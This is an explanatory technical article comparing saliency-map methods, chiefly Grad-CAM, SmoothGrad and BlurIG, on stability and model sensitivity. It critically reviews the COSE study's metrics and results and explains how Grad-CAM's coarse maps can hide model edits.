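# Localisation and stability in saliency maps: Grad-CAM compared with SmoothGrad and BlurIG

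## What is a saliency map, and what should it do when the image or the model changes?

A saliency map is an array of scores, laid out like an image, that shows how much each part of a picture mattered to a model's output. People mostly see it as a heat map over the picture. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixels and returns one number for each class, such as "flamingo" or "car". Researchers and engineers use saliency maps to check medical classifiers, look for bias and find out why a network makes mistakes. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and BlurIG are three of many methods for computing these maps, and they can give visibly different results for the same picture and network. They also differ in how much their maps change when someone alters the picture slightly or retrains the network.

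### From a class score to a map

A classifier computes a class score, $S_c(I)$, for each class $c$ on image $I$. A last step, the softmax, normally turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the scores rather than the probabilities, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

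Their saliency map is the simplest one. They began with a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, which has one weight per pixel value, so that the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

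$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This array is the input gradient, which a single backward pass through the network produces. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in magnitude. A bright pixel on the map is one where a small change in value would change the class score a lot.

What a small change would do is not always what the pixel contributed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, normally a black one, and collects gradients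 all along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class, $i$ indexes the pixel values, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a baseline of 0 in the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the input receives a score of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the whole rise in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 intermediate images. Any smooth path from baseline to image gives a map with the same property, so the path doesn't have to be a straight line. BlurIG follows a path of blurred copies of the image.

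The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ multiplies the picture itself into the map, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores zero whatever the network computes. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients reduces to weight times pixel difference, so even a model with random weights gives a map in which a noisy version of the picture shows through. (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) prints half the weight times pixel difference, which looks like a slip, since the scores would then add up to only half of the change in output.)

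### Grain and localisation

The grain of a saliency map is the size of the smallest region it can score separately. An input gradient has a grain of one pixel. Grad-CAM's map, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, has only the resolution of the internal layer it is computed from, and software then enlarges it to fit the image. Localisation, which is separate from grain, is how well the highlighted area matches the area that actually mattered.

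A saliency map can be sharp and still highlight the wrong place. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a car classifier that could rely on the highway in the background, because cars and highways so often appear together. If a network did this, an edge detector run on one of its photographs would trace the car's windows and wheels to the pixel but miss that the network was relying on the road. A grid of 49 squares with the brightest one over the road would be much coarser but localise the evidence much better. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector with several saliency methods, using a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and found some of the outputs strikingly similar, although an edge detector doesn't use a network at all.

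Researchers sometimes score localisation by the share of a map that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The edge map of the car would score well on that measure. Sundararajan and colleagues recognised the difficulty: their own map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also marked the leaf, and such context may contribute to a prediction. Because a box records only where the object is, and hardly any data set records what a trained network used, much of the testing is indirect. Researchers alter the image or the network and check whether the map responds as it should.

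### Stability and model sensitivity

Let $\Phi(f, x)$ be the map that a method $\Phi$ produces for model $f$ and image $x$. Some changes to an image, such as a mild shift in brightness or a left-right flip, do not change the predicted class. The map should then stay the same or move with the image. For a brightness shift $h$, this means $\Phi(f, h(x)) = \Phi(f, x)$. For a flip $g$, the map should flip too, so we flip it back before comparing: $g^{-1}(\Phi(f, g(x))) = \Phi(f, x)$. The less a map changes in this comparison, the more stable it is. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) call this property consistency in *COSE*.

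The map should change, on the other hand, when the model comes to compute something different. How much it changes when the model's weights change is its model sensitivity, and here a high value is welcome. (The similarly named "max-sensitivity" measures how far a map moves under small changes to the input, which is instability.)

Expecting a map to stay stable assumes that a network predicting the same class does so for the same reasons, which may not be true. If a darker photograph hides the car's wheels, the network may rely on the road instead, and the map should then change. Two studies take precautions against this problem, though neither precaution proves that the network's reasons stayed the same. Daroya and colleagues use only alterations that their networks also met in training. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, discard every pair of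 images on which the top class differs. They mention a stricter filter that would also discard pairs where the model's confidence shifts too much, but leave its effect as an open question.

A model-sensitive saliency map should sometimes change even when the model's output does not, as a toy model from Adebayo and colleagues shows. Take $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, and suppose retraining changes the weights from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$. The output stays at 4, but the gradient map correctly changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, because the second input now contributes more than the first. Daroya and colleagues count a model change only where the output changes, so their score would miss this case, where a map is arguably most useful.

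A change in a model's weights should not always change the map, though. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for every possible input receive identical maps, even if their internals differ. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, objects that saliency maps show where a model finds its evidence but not what it perceives there. So if retraining led a network to recognise a car door by its shape instead of its colour, even a good map could stay the same.

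Either demand is easy to meet alone. A method that returns the same grey rectangle for every image and every network is perfectly stable, but it cannot reflect changes to the network. A method that returns random noise on each call gives a different map after every retraining, but its maps differ just as much when neither the image nor the network has changed.

Meeting both demands does not guarantee good localisation. Suppose an edge detector keeps only the strongest few per cent of edges, with the exact percentage taken from a checksum of the network's weights. Its output moves with the image, hardly reacts to mild changes in brightness, and changes with almost any retraining, but it does not show which parts of the image the network relied on. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar similarly warn, about their own benchmark, that a method can be perfectly stable and still mark irrelevant features.

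### Model edits

A model edit is any change to the weights of a trained model. The model may be trained further on the same data, or fine-tuned, which means trained further on new data or a new task. Engineers may compress it by deleting or rounding off weights so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. They may also make a targeted change that inserts or removes one behaviour.

Someone who edits a model usually wants to know whether the edit worked, and test accuracy may not show this. Suppose a team fine-tunes the highway-dependent classifier on cars in garages and fields. If every car in the old test set is on a highway, accuracy on that set may be excellent both before and after fine-tuning. Saliency maps of the same photographs from both versions could show whether the classifier now relies on the bodywork instead of the road. After compressing a model, the team hopes the maps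 will stay the same, and a shifted map is a reason to look closer. If someone plants a behaviour, such as classifying any image with a certain sticker as a car, maps of images with the sticker should highlight the sticker only after the edit.

Experimenters have mostly used cruder changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's layers with random values, starting at the output end, and checked whether the maps noticeably changed. Daroya and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict how an explanation ought to change after such damage. They instead compared copies of each network saved early in training with the finished one, to match more closely what practitioners do. The objection has some force, but the randomisation test is still useful as a minimum requirement. If a map stays much the same after everything the network learned has been erased, it cannot help anyone debug that network.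 Even a map that passes the test may not respond to a small edit.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Stability and model sensitivity both need a number for the likeness of two maps. The commonest choice for images is the structural similarity index, SSIM. For maps $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $v_{AB}$, it is the product of two fractions, the first comparing average brightness and the second comparing pattern:

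$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Identical maps score 1. Papers on saliency often give the range as 0 to 1, although the score goes below zero when bright areas in one map overlap dark areas in the other. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compute the score in a sliding window of 11 by 11 pixels and average the results.

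The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, but their values can also change the score considerably. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar set them to $0.01^2$ and $0.03^2$, while Daroya and colleagues print 0.01 and 0.03. The customary definition squares them, so the difference may only be one of notation. If the printed values are literal, a dim region where the two maps contain unrelated noise with equal means and a variance of 0.001 scores 0.31 with the squared constants and 0.94 with the others.

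Spearman rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares their order. With $n$ scores per map, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of position $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 in their results means the orders are unrelated.

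Top-$k$ overlap compares only the positions of the $k$ highest scores in each map. It is the number of positions in both top-$k$ sets divided by the number in at least one. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use $k = 100$ out of 150,528 values, or 0.07% of the map.

These measures can disagree badly, as three invented maps of six cells show:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
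| Map A | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Map B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Map C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

A and B have the same single peak over a faint background. With the whole map as one window and the squared constants, their SSIM is 0.996. Their rank correlation is −0.14, because the background cells have swapped order and each cell counts equally. Their top-1 overlap is 1 and their top-2 overlap is 1/3. A and C rank their cells in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1 and their top-$k$ overlap is 1 for any $k$, but their SSIM is only 0.26 because A marks one cell and C marks five.

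The same thing happens with real networks. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network layer by layer, its Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. SSIM and a rank correlation computed on absolute values both reflected this similarity. When the plus and minus signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Depending on the measure, an experimenter could report from these maps that the method ignores the model or that it responds to changes in the model at once.

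### The reported tension

Daroya and colleagues reported that stability and model sensitivity often conflict in existing methods. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late internal layer, marks general areas that stay stable when the image is altered. They argue that the breadth of these areas also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a change to the model. SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, and BlurIG mark more specific areas, but their maps tend to shift even when altering the image leaves the prediction unchanged. If that is right, anyone checking a model edit has to choose between a map too broad to show where the edit took effect and a finer one that might have shifted for other reasons.

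## Where was this trade-off reported, and what did the measurements show?

Daroya and colleagues reported the trade-off in a ten-page paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2023. They set out to rank saliency methods with a new score, COSE (COnsistency-SEnsitivity), which is high only when a method is both consistent and sensitive. Their remarks about broad, stable maps and fine, unstable ones take up a single paragraph of advice to designers of new methods, near the end of the paper. Their measurements support some of those remarks much better than others.

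### What the study compared

The study covers Grad-CAM, BlurIG, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and three other methods. Grad-CAM++ modifies Grad-CAM by using second-order derivatives. Guided IG modifies Integrated Gradients by choosing its path step by step, moving the pixels with the smallest derivatives first. LIME hides random parts of the picture and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, so it scores patches of neighbouring pixels. Daroya and colleagues ran each method with its recommended settings, such as 50 noisy copies per image for SmoothGrad and 100 steps for BlurIG. For Grad-CAM, they used the layers that a public software library suggests for each network.

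The researchers used eleven networks built on four designs. ResNet50 and ConvNext are convolutional networks, which work up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information between them. Each design had one version pre-trained with labels and at least one pre-trained without. They fine-tuned every network on five data sets: CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes), Caltech101 (101 kinds of object), EuroSAT (satellite images of land), Oxford102 (102 kinds of flower) and CUB200 (200 bird species).

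The paper reports that every model averages at least 75% accuracy, but the supplement by Daroya and colleagues lists one version of ConvNext that averages 68% and classifies only 53% of the bird images correctly. CUB200, the bird dataset, had the lowest average accuracy across models at 75%, compared with 95% for EuroSAT.

Daroya and colleagues altered the images in thirteen ways. Five are geometric: two flips, shifts along either axis, and rotation. The other eight are photometric, such as blurring and changes to brightness or contrast, which affect colours and sharpness but leave everything in place. The paper calls these changes natural, but the word doesn't fit some of them well. Rotations go up to 135 degrees, and the darkest brightness setting, −0.99, leaves about 1% of the original brightness in the usual implementation.

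They changed the model by using checkpoints, the copies of each network saved during training, instead of the older randomisation test. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) describes a version of that test that randomises one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights.

### How to compute the score

Consistency is the average SSIM between the map of an image and the map of its altered copy, over all pairs for which the predicted class stays the same. With $h$ for a photometric alteration, $g$ for a geometric one, and $N$ for the number of such pairs,

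$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{(x,h)} \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\Phi(f,x),\,\Phi(f,h(x))\big) + \sum_{(x,g)} \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\Phi(f,x),\,g^{-1}(\Phi(f,g(x)))\big)\Big]$$

Sensitivity uses the pairs for which the predicted class changes, and it rewards difference instead of likeness. Writing $d$ for $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$, $f'$ for a checkpoint, and $M$ for the number of these pairs,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\Big[\sum_{(x,h)} d\big(\Phi(f,x),\,\Phi(f,h(x))\big) + \sum_{(x,g)} d\big(\Phi(f,x),\,g^{-1}(\Phi(f,g(x)))\big) + \sum_{(x,f')} d\big(\Phi(f,x),\,\Phi(f',x)\big)\Big]$$

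Only the sum over checkpoints measures model sensitivity. The other two sums reward a map for changing when an altered image, which may be nearly black, changes the network's answer. Daroya and colleagues give no average for the checkpoint sum alone, so a method's sensitivity could be high mostly because of its response to altered images.

COSE is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{consistency}} \times 100\%$$

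In an invented case with six comparisons, the class stays the same in three, with SSIM values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average, 0.8, is the consistency. The class changes in the other three, with SSIM values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.5. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.615$, or 61.5%. This is lower than their ordinary average of 65% because the scores are unequal. The uniform grey rectangle from the previous section has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

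The scale is easy to misread, because 50% is already the most that a method can get without telling the two kinds of pair apart. Suppose its maps have an average SSIM of $q$ whether or not the class changes. Consistency is then $q$, sensitivity is $1-q$, and COSE is $2q(1-q)$, which peaks at 50% when $q$ is 0.5. A score above 50% therefore proves that maps are more alike on average when the class stays the same. How much more has a lower limit too: because a harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, the gap in mean SSIM must be at least twice the COSE score minus 1. (A score below 50% proves nothing either way. Maps with an SSIM of 0.95 for unchanged classes and 0.75 for changed ones get just under 40%.)

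COSE stays the same if the values for consistency and sensitivity are swapped. A method with a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores 61.5%, and so does a method with the reverse. The main results table gives only this combined score, so it does not show whether a method trades one component for the other. Grad-CAM's overall 64.66% would roughly fit a consistency of 0.90 with a sensitivity of 0.50, the reverse, or 0.65 for both.

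### Grad-CAM came first, narrowly by one measure and clearly by another

The table below shows the overall results. The last column is the correlation between a network's accuracy under an alteration and how similar its maps were before and after the alteration.

| Method | COSE with SSIM | COSE with Spearman | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 77.84% | 0.22 |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 62.91% | −0.03 |
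| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 59.60% | −0.01 |
| LIME | 60.11% | 66.88% | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 58.65% | −0.29 |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 56.03% | −0.31 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 56.41% | −0.10 |

With SSIM, the minimum gap between unchanged and changed predictions is 0.29 for Grad-CAM, 0.26 for BlurIG and 0.16 for SmoothGrad. So all three respond to the difference, SmoothGrad perhaps least. Grad-CAM's lead over BlurIG is only 1.4 points, and the table has no error margins. Because BlurIG, SmoothGrad and LIME are slow to run, Daroya and colleagues tested them on 3,060 data points for each network and data set, a tenth of the number they used for the other methods.

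Grad-CAM had the highest score in 65% of the settings, BlurIG in 22.5%, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ in 5% each, and Guided IG in 2.5%. These shares are consistent with 40 settings (four designs, pre-trained with or without labels, on five data sets), which would mean Grad-CAM scored highest in 26 and BlurIG in nine. The main table merges the pre-training versions into 20 rows, and Grad-CAM leads in 13. BlurIG leads in three, all on Caltech101. ViT-B/16 counts most in the overall scores because four of the eleven networks use that design, but Grad-CAM still leads BlurIG, by 64.4% to 62.9%, when the four designs are weighted equally.

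The choice of network also made a large difference. Transformers had a higher average COSE than convolutional networks for every method. Daroya and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the transformers' view of the whole image. However, Grad-CAM++ did better with the convolutional ConvNext than with either transformer on all five data sets. Neither pre-training without labels nor replacing ResNet50 or ViT-B/16 with a larger network of the same kind made much difference.

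The researchers recomputed COSE with Spearman rank correlation and called the results very similar to those with SSIM. Grad-CAM stays first, but its lead over BlurIG grows from 1.4 to 14.9 points, and LIME moves from fourth place to second. The two methods that gain most, Grad-CAM and LIME, both score regions. As in the six-cell example earlier, faint background pixels that swap ranks lower a rank correlation, and a smooth map probably has fewer such swaps. The scale may also have contributed, since rank correlation can be negative and $1-\rho$ can then exceed 1. The researchers don't say in the supplement whether they rescaled it. Either way, the size of Grad-CAM's lead depends heavily on the similarity measure.

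Daroya and colleagues also checked whether maps track a network's accuracy during training. They plotted each checkpoint's accuracy against the SSIM between its maps and the finished network's maps. If a method reflects what the network has learned, its maps should approach the final ones as accuracy rises. Grad-CAM and LIME showed this pattern, and the researchers concluded that Grad-CAM can reflect changing model behaviour. This is some evidence against the view that broad maps respond poorly to model changes, but it doesn't refute that view, because a map can change a lot over the course of training and still not show where a small edit took effect.

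Grad-CAM and LIME again stood out when the researchers altered the images instead of the model (last column of the table), but the correlations are weak. Accuracy accounts for about 5% of the variation in how similar Grad-CAM's maps were (0.22 squared) and 11% for LIME's. SmoothGrad's correlation of −0.29 is in the wrong direction, since its maps tended to be more similar when the alterations reduced the network's accuracy more.

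### Do broad maps explain Grad-CAM's weak spot?

Daroya and colleagues write that because Grad-CAM highlights such large areas, "it's more difficult to isolate differences due to model changes". As evidence they point to a figure with maps of a bird and a dog. The figure shows how broad Grad-CAM's maps are, but it compares original images with flipped and equalised copies using the same ResNet50 network throughout, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the model.

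Their other evidence is CUB200. Telling 200 bird species apart often depends on small details, such as the colour of a wing bar, and a method that marks half the bird might miss a switch from one detail to another. Most methods scored lowest on this data set, and Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ struggled because they emphasise large areas. Integrated Gradients and Guided IG, which pick out details, did better. The COSE scores on CUB200 for the main methods were:

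| Network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | BlurIG | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 60.61% | 47.89% | 54.15% | 61.20% |
| ResNet50 | 44.01% | 52.38% | 58.63% | 60.05% |
| Swin-T | 62.51% | 56.05% | 62.37% | 64.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.80% | 53.70% | 59.07% | 60.42% |
| Average | 58.0% | 52.5% | 58.6% | 61.4% |

On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scores 44.01%, far below the finer methods, which fits the explanation. Sensitivity was probably the weaker component of the score, because Daroya and colleagues found convolutional networks slightly ahead of transformers on consistency for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Maps that change little when either the image or the prediction changes would produce such a score.

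But the other three rows don't fit. With ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM has the highest score of all seven methods, and with Swin-T and ConvNext it is within two points of the top. The coarseness of its maps is unlikely to explain the difference. ResNet50, ConvNext and Swin-T all shrink the image by a factor of 32 by their last stage, so Grad-CAM would normally produce a 7 by 7 grid with each of them for a 224 by 224 pixel image. (The only detail in the supplement is that the layer depended on the model.) If it did so here, Grad-CAM scored 44%, 61% and 63% on three networks with equally coarse maps.

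SmoothGrad is a still clearer counterexample because it scores single pixels, yet it averages 52.5% on the birds, below Grad-CAM's 58.0%. Excluding ResNet50, Grad-CAM's average is 4.7 points lower on CUB200 than on the other four data sets, while SmoothGrad's is 8.0 points lower. If breadth were the main problem with bird photographs, SmoothGrad should have dropped less than Grad-CAM. The Oxford102 results also count against that explanation. That data set requires a network to separate many similar-looking kinds of flowers, and Grad-CAM had the highest COSE there with all four network designs.

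Integrated Gradients is the best evidence for the idea that detail helps. It came first on the bird images of CUB200, leading with three of the four designs, but SmoothGrad, which is also a pixel-level method, came second to last. Pixel-level detail may be useful for such images, but it was clearly not sufficient.

Apart from grain, part of the low score on CUB200 could come from COSE penalising maps that correctly stay the same when the predicted class changes. For example, darkening a photograph might make a network change its answer from one species of gull to another. If both answers depend on the head, the right map would mark the head both times, but COSE would score it lower for not changing with the class. Such cases are probably more common with the 200 similar species in CUB200 than with the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

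### How BlurIG can be both robust and unstable

In their results, Daroya and colleagues list BlurIG, after Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, among the methods that are robust to changes in the image. Two pages later, they write that SmoothGrad and BlurIG tend to be unstable under such changes. Both statements can be true because the first is about rank. BlurIG had the third-highest average consistency of the seven methods, but it could still be far below the top two. In five example pairs in the supplement, BlurIG's SSIM values range from 0.25 to 0.54 and Grad-CAM's from 0.71 to 0.97, though five pairs are too few to estimate the averages reliably.

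The average over thirteen alterations also hides differences between kinds of alteration. On their project page, Daroya and colleagues report that most methods handle photometric changes less well than geometric ones. For the bird and the dog, the finer methods seemed to handle a left-right flip but not equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values more evenly. Stronger photometric changes generally lowered consistency and raised sensitivity, whereas the strength of a geometric change made little difference. A figure caption gives the opposite directions for photometric changes, apparently by mistake. BlurIG's maps may therefore follow a flipped image fairly well but still shift when only the colours change.

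For someone checking a model edit, the instability matters more than the rank. If the maps of two ordinary copies of a photograph have an SSIM of 0.5, a similar difference between two models' maps is hard to interpret, even if most other methods are worse.

### From checkpoints to model edits

The study is about training in general, while inspecting a model edit is a narrower problem. Between an early checkpoint and the finished network, weights change throughout the network and accuracy may rise by tens of points. A targeted edit may change one behaviour on a few images, so a method could respond well to the changes from training and still miss the edit altogether.

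Daroya and colleagues also had no ground truth for where a change should appear. SSIM measures how much two maps differ, but not whether they differ in the right place. If a network relied on a bird's feet early in training and on its beak at the end, a map that moved from the feet to the beak could have the same sensitivity as one that moved from the sky to a branch. COSE therefore cannot directly test the claim that Grad-CAM hides the location of a change, even though this is the part of the trade-off that matters most for model edits.

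Daroya and colleagues have released their code, trained networks and outputs, so other researchers can check the calculations. Their code page gives the same table as the paper. An independent replication with new networks would be more informative, because checking the calculations doesn't test the study's design. Few researchers seem to have adopted the COSE metric so far. Studies that test both properties tend to use their own measures, some of which avoid problems that COSE has.

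*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), for instance, also uses SSIM for two opposite purposes. High values are good in its continuity test, where two maps should be similar, and low values are good in its contrastivity test, which compares maps of one image for two different classes. It reports the two results separately, so a very stable method and a very responsive one can't get the same score. However, the contrastivity test changes the class being explained without changing the model.

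Fel describes a measure, ReCo, that is closer to the problem of comparing models. It takes maps from several networks for the same image, groups the distances between them by whether the networks' predictions agree, and finds the threshold that best separates the two groups. A score of 1 means the separation is perfect. If the distance between maps were always 0.3 when predictions agree and 0.4 when they disagree, ReCo would be 1. If COSE used the same distances, consistency would be 0.7, sensitivity 0.4, and the score about 51%, barely above what a method can reach without distinguishing the cases. A broad map that changes only slightly but reliably could therefore be more useful for detecting a changed model than its COSE score suggests.

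*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes SenC, a more recent metric with a confusingly similar name. SenC tests whether predictions and explanations are sensitive to the same input features. Its results are not further evidence on the trade-off between stability and model sensitivity.

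## Why does Grad-CAM mark broad regions, and what does that hide about a model edit?

The steps Grad-CAM uses to compute a map explain why its maps stay stable when the image changes. They also show which model edits Grad-CAM misses, something the COSE scores of Daroya and colleagues could not show.

### From feature maps to a heat map

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, is present at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to whole object parts while keeping the spatial layout that later layers lose.

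Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to every number in these feature maps. It then averages the gradient over all positions, which gives one weight per feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. A feature map has a large positive weight if raising its values would, on average, raise the class score a lot. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them all up, and replaces negative totals with zero:

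$$L_{ij}^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

Software then usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. The enlargement usually uses bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest cells.

Suppose there are two feature maps with three positions each. One responds to beaks and has the values (4, 0, 0) and a weight of 0.5. The other responds to grass and has the values (0, 2, 6) and a weight of −0.5. The weighted sum is (2, −1, −3). Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the map before rescaling is (2, 0, 0).

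ResNet-50 and many other networks end by averaging each feature map over all positions and multiplying the averages by class weights $w_k^c$. The gradient is then $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, and so is the Grad-CAM weight. For such a network, the cells add up to the class score if we keep the negative values and include the output layer's constant $b_c$:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

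At this point, Grad-CAM has divided the whole class score among the cells. It loses information about an edit to ResNet-50 only inside the cells or in the steps that follow the sum.

### Forty-nine values for 50,176 pixels

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. Grad-CAM condenses these 100,352 numbers into 49, one for each 32-by-32-pixel square of the image.

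A bird's beak measuring 12 by 12 pixels covers about 14% of a 32 by 32 pixel cell. A randomly placed beak crosses a cell boundary 57% of the time, because only 21 of the 32 possible offsets along each axis keep it inside one cell.

Enlarging the map spreads the highlight further. A cell's value has its full weight at the centre of the cell and fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells, 32 pixels away. For a pixel at a horizontal distance $u$ and a vertical distance $v$ from the centre, the weight is

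$$\Big(1-\frac{|u|}{32}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{|v|}{32}\Big)$$

One cell therefore colours an area of roughly 64 by 64 pixels, four times its own area. If only the beak mattered, it would still fill just 3.5% of the highlighted area. The brightest point, at the cell's centre, may also miss the beak. If the beak sits in a corner of the cell, it starts 4 pixels from the centre along both axes, and the highlight drops to a quarter of its peak at the beak's far corner.

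Two effects 20 pixels apart in the same row share a cell in 12 of 32 positions. In the other 20 positions they fall into neighbouring cells, but the enlarged map still shows a single blob because interpolation leaves no dip between two adjacent centres. The map can show two separate peaks only if a weaker cell lies between them, so the effects must be at least 33 pixels apart.

Some networks have smaller cells, such as VGG-16, an older network whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid of cells 16 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues found that even at this resolution, Grad-CAM maps failed to highlight some very thin bicycles, and they suspected that the grid was too coarse.

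### Edits that leave the map unchanged

Suppose a cell in a Grad-CAM map has a value of 10, of which 2 comes from a bird's beak, 3 from its eye and 5 from the plumage around them. (This is a simplification, because a network's layers combine pixels in non-linear ways.) An edit that halves the beak's contribution lowers the cell's value from 10 to 9, and this small change is spread over the whole highlight. If an edit shifts the beak's entire contribution to the eye, the value stays at 10 and the map doesn't change. The beak can still contribute most of the value even if it covers little of the cell. If the network relied on the beak alone, the cell would show the full effect of an edit, but not where in the cell it came from.

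Removing negative values can hide a much larger change. In the earlier example, suppose an edit changes the weight of the grass feature from −0.5 to −0.1. The weighted sum becomes (2, −0.2, −0.6), which would raise the class score by 3.2 in a network like ResNet-50, but the map is still (2, 0, 0).

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they kept them, the error rate for drawing a box around the right object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Removing negative values therefore makes sense for finding objects, but it can hide the effect of a model edit, which may work by making the network count something against a class.

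Rescaling each map so that its largest value is 1 can show a change in the wrong place. If an edit raises the largest cell from 4 to 8 and leaves another at 2, the first cell appears as 1 both times, while the second drops from 0.5 to 0.25. An edit that halves every cell does not change the rescaled map.

A Grad-CAM map may reveal little about the strength of a prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They presented this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that someone checking a model edit can see the map mark the same region even when the probability of the class has fallen almost to zero.

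### When averaging the gradient matters

In some networks, the gradient varies by position, and averaging it can hide a change in which side of the image the model uses. For example, a single feature map might have the value 4 on both the left and the right, while the output layer uses only the left value, with a weight of 1. The gradient is (1, 0) and its average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks both sides equally, as (2, 2). If an edit makes the output layer use only the right value, the gradient becomes (0, 1), but its average and the map stay the same.

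Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this weakness and proposed HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each position by its own gradient instead of the average gradient. Using a ResNet-34 modified so that its gradients differ by position, they asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps. Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted region to be larger for 16 of the 20 kinds of object, including dogs (71% to 14%). For potted plants, they more often judged HiResCAM's region to be larger (68% to 22%), so averaging the gradient doesn't always make a map broader.

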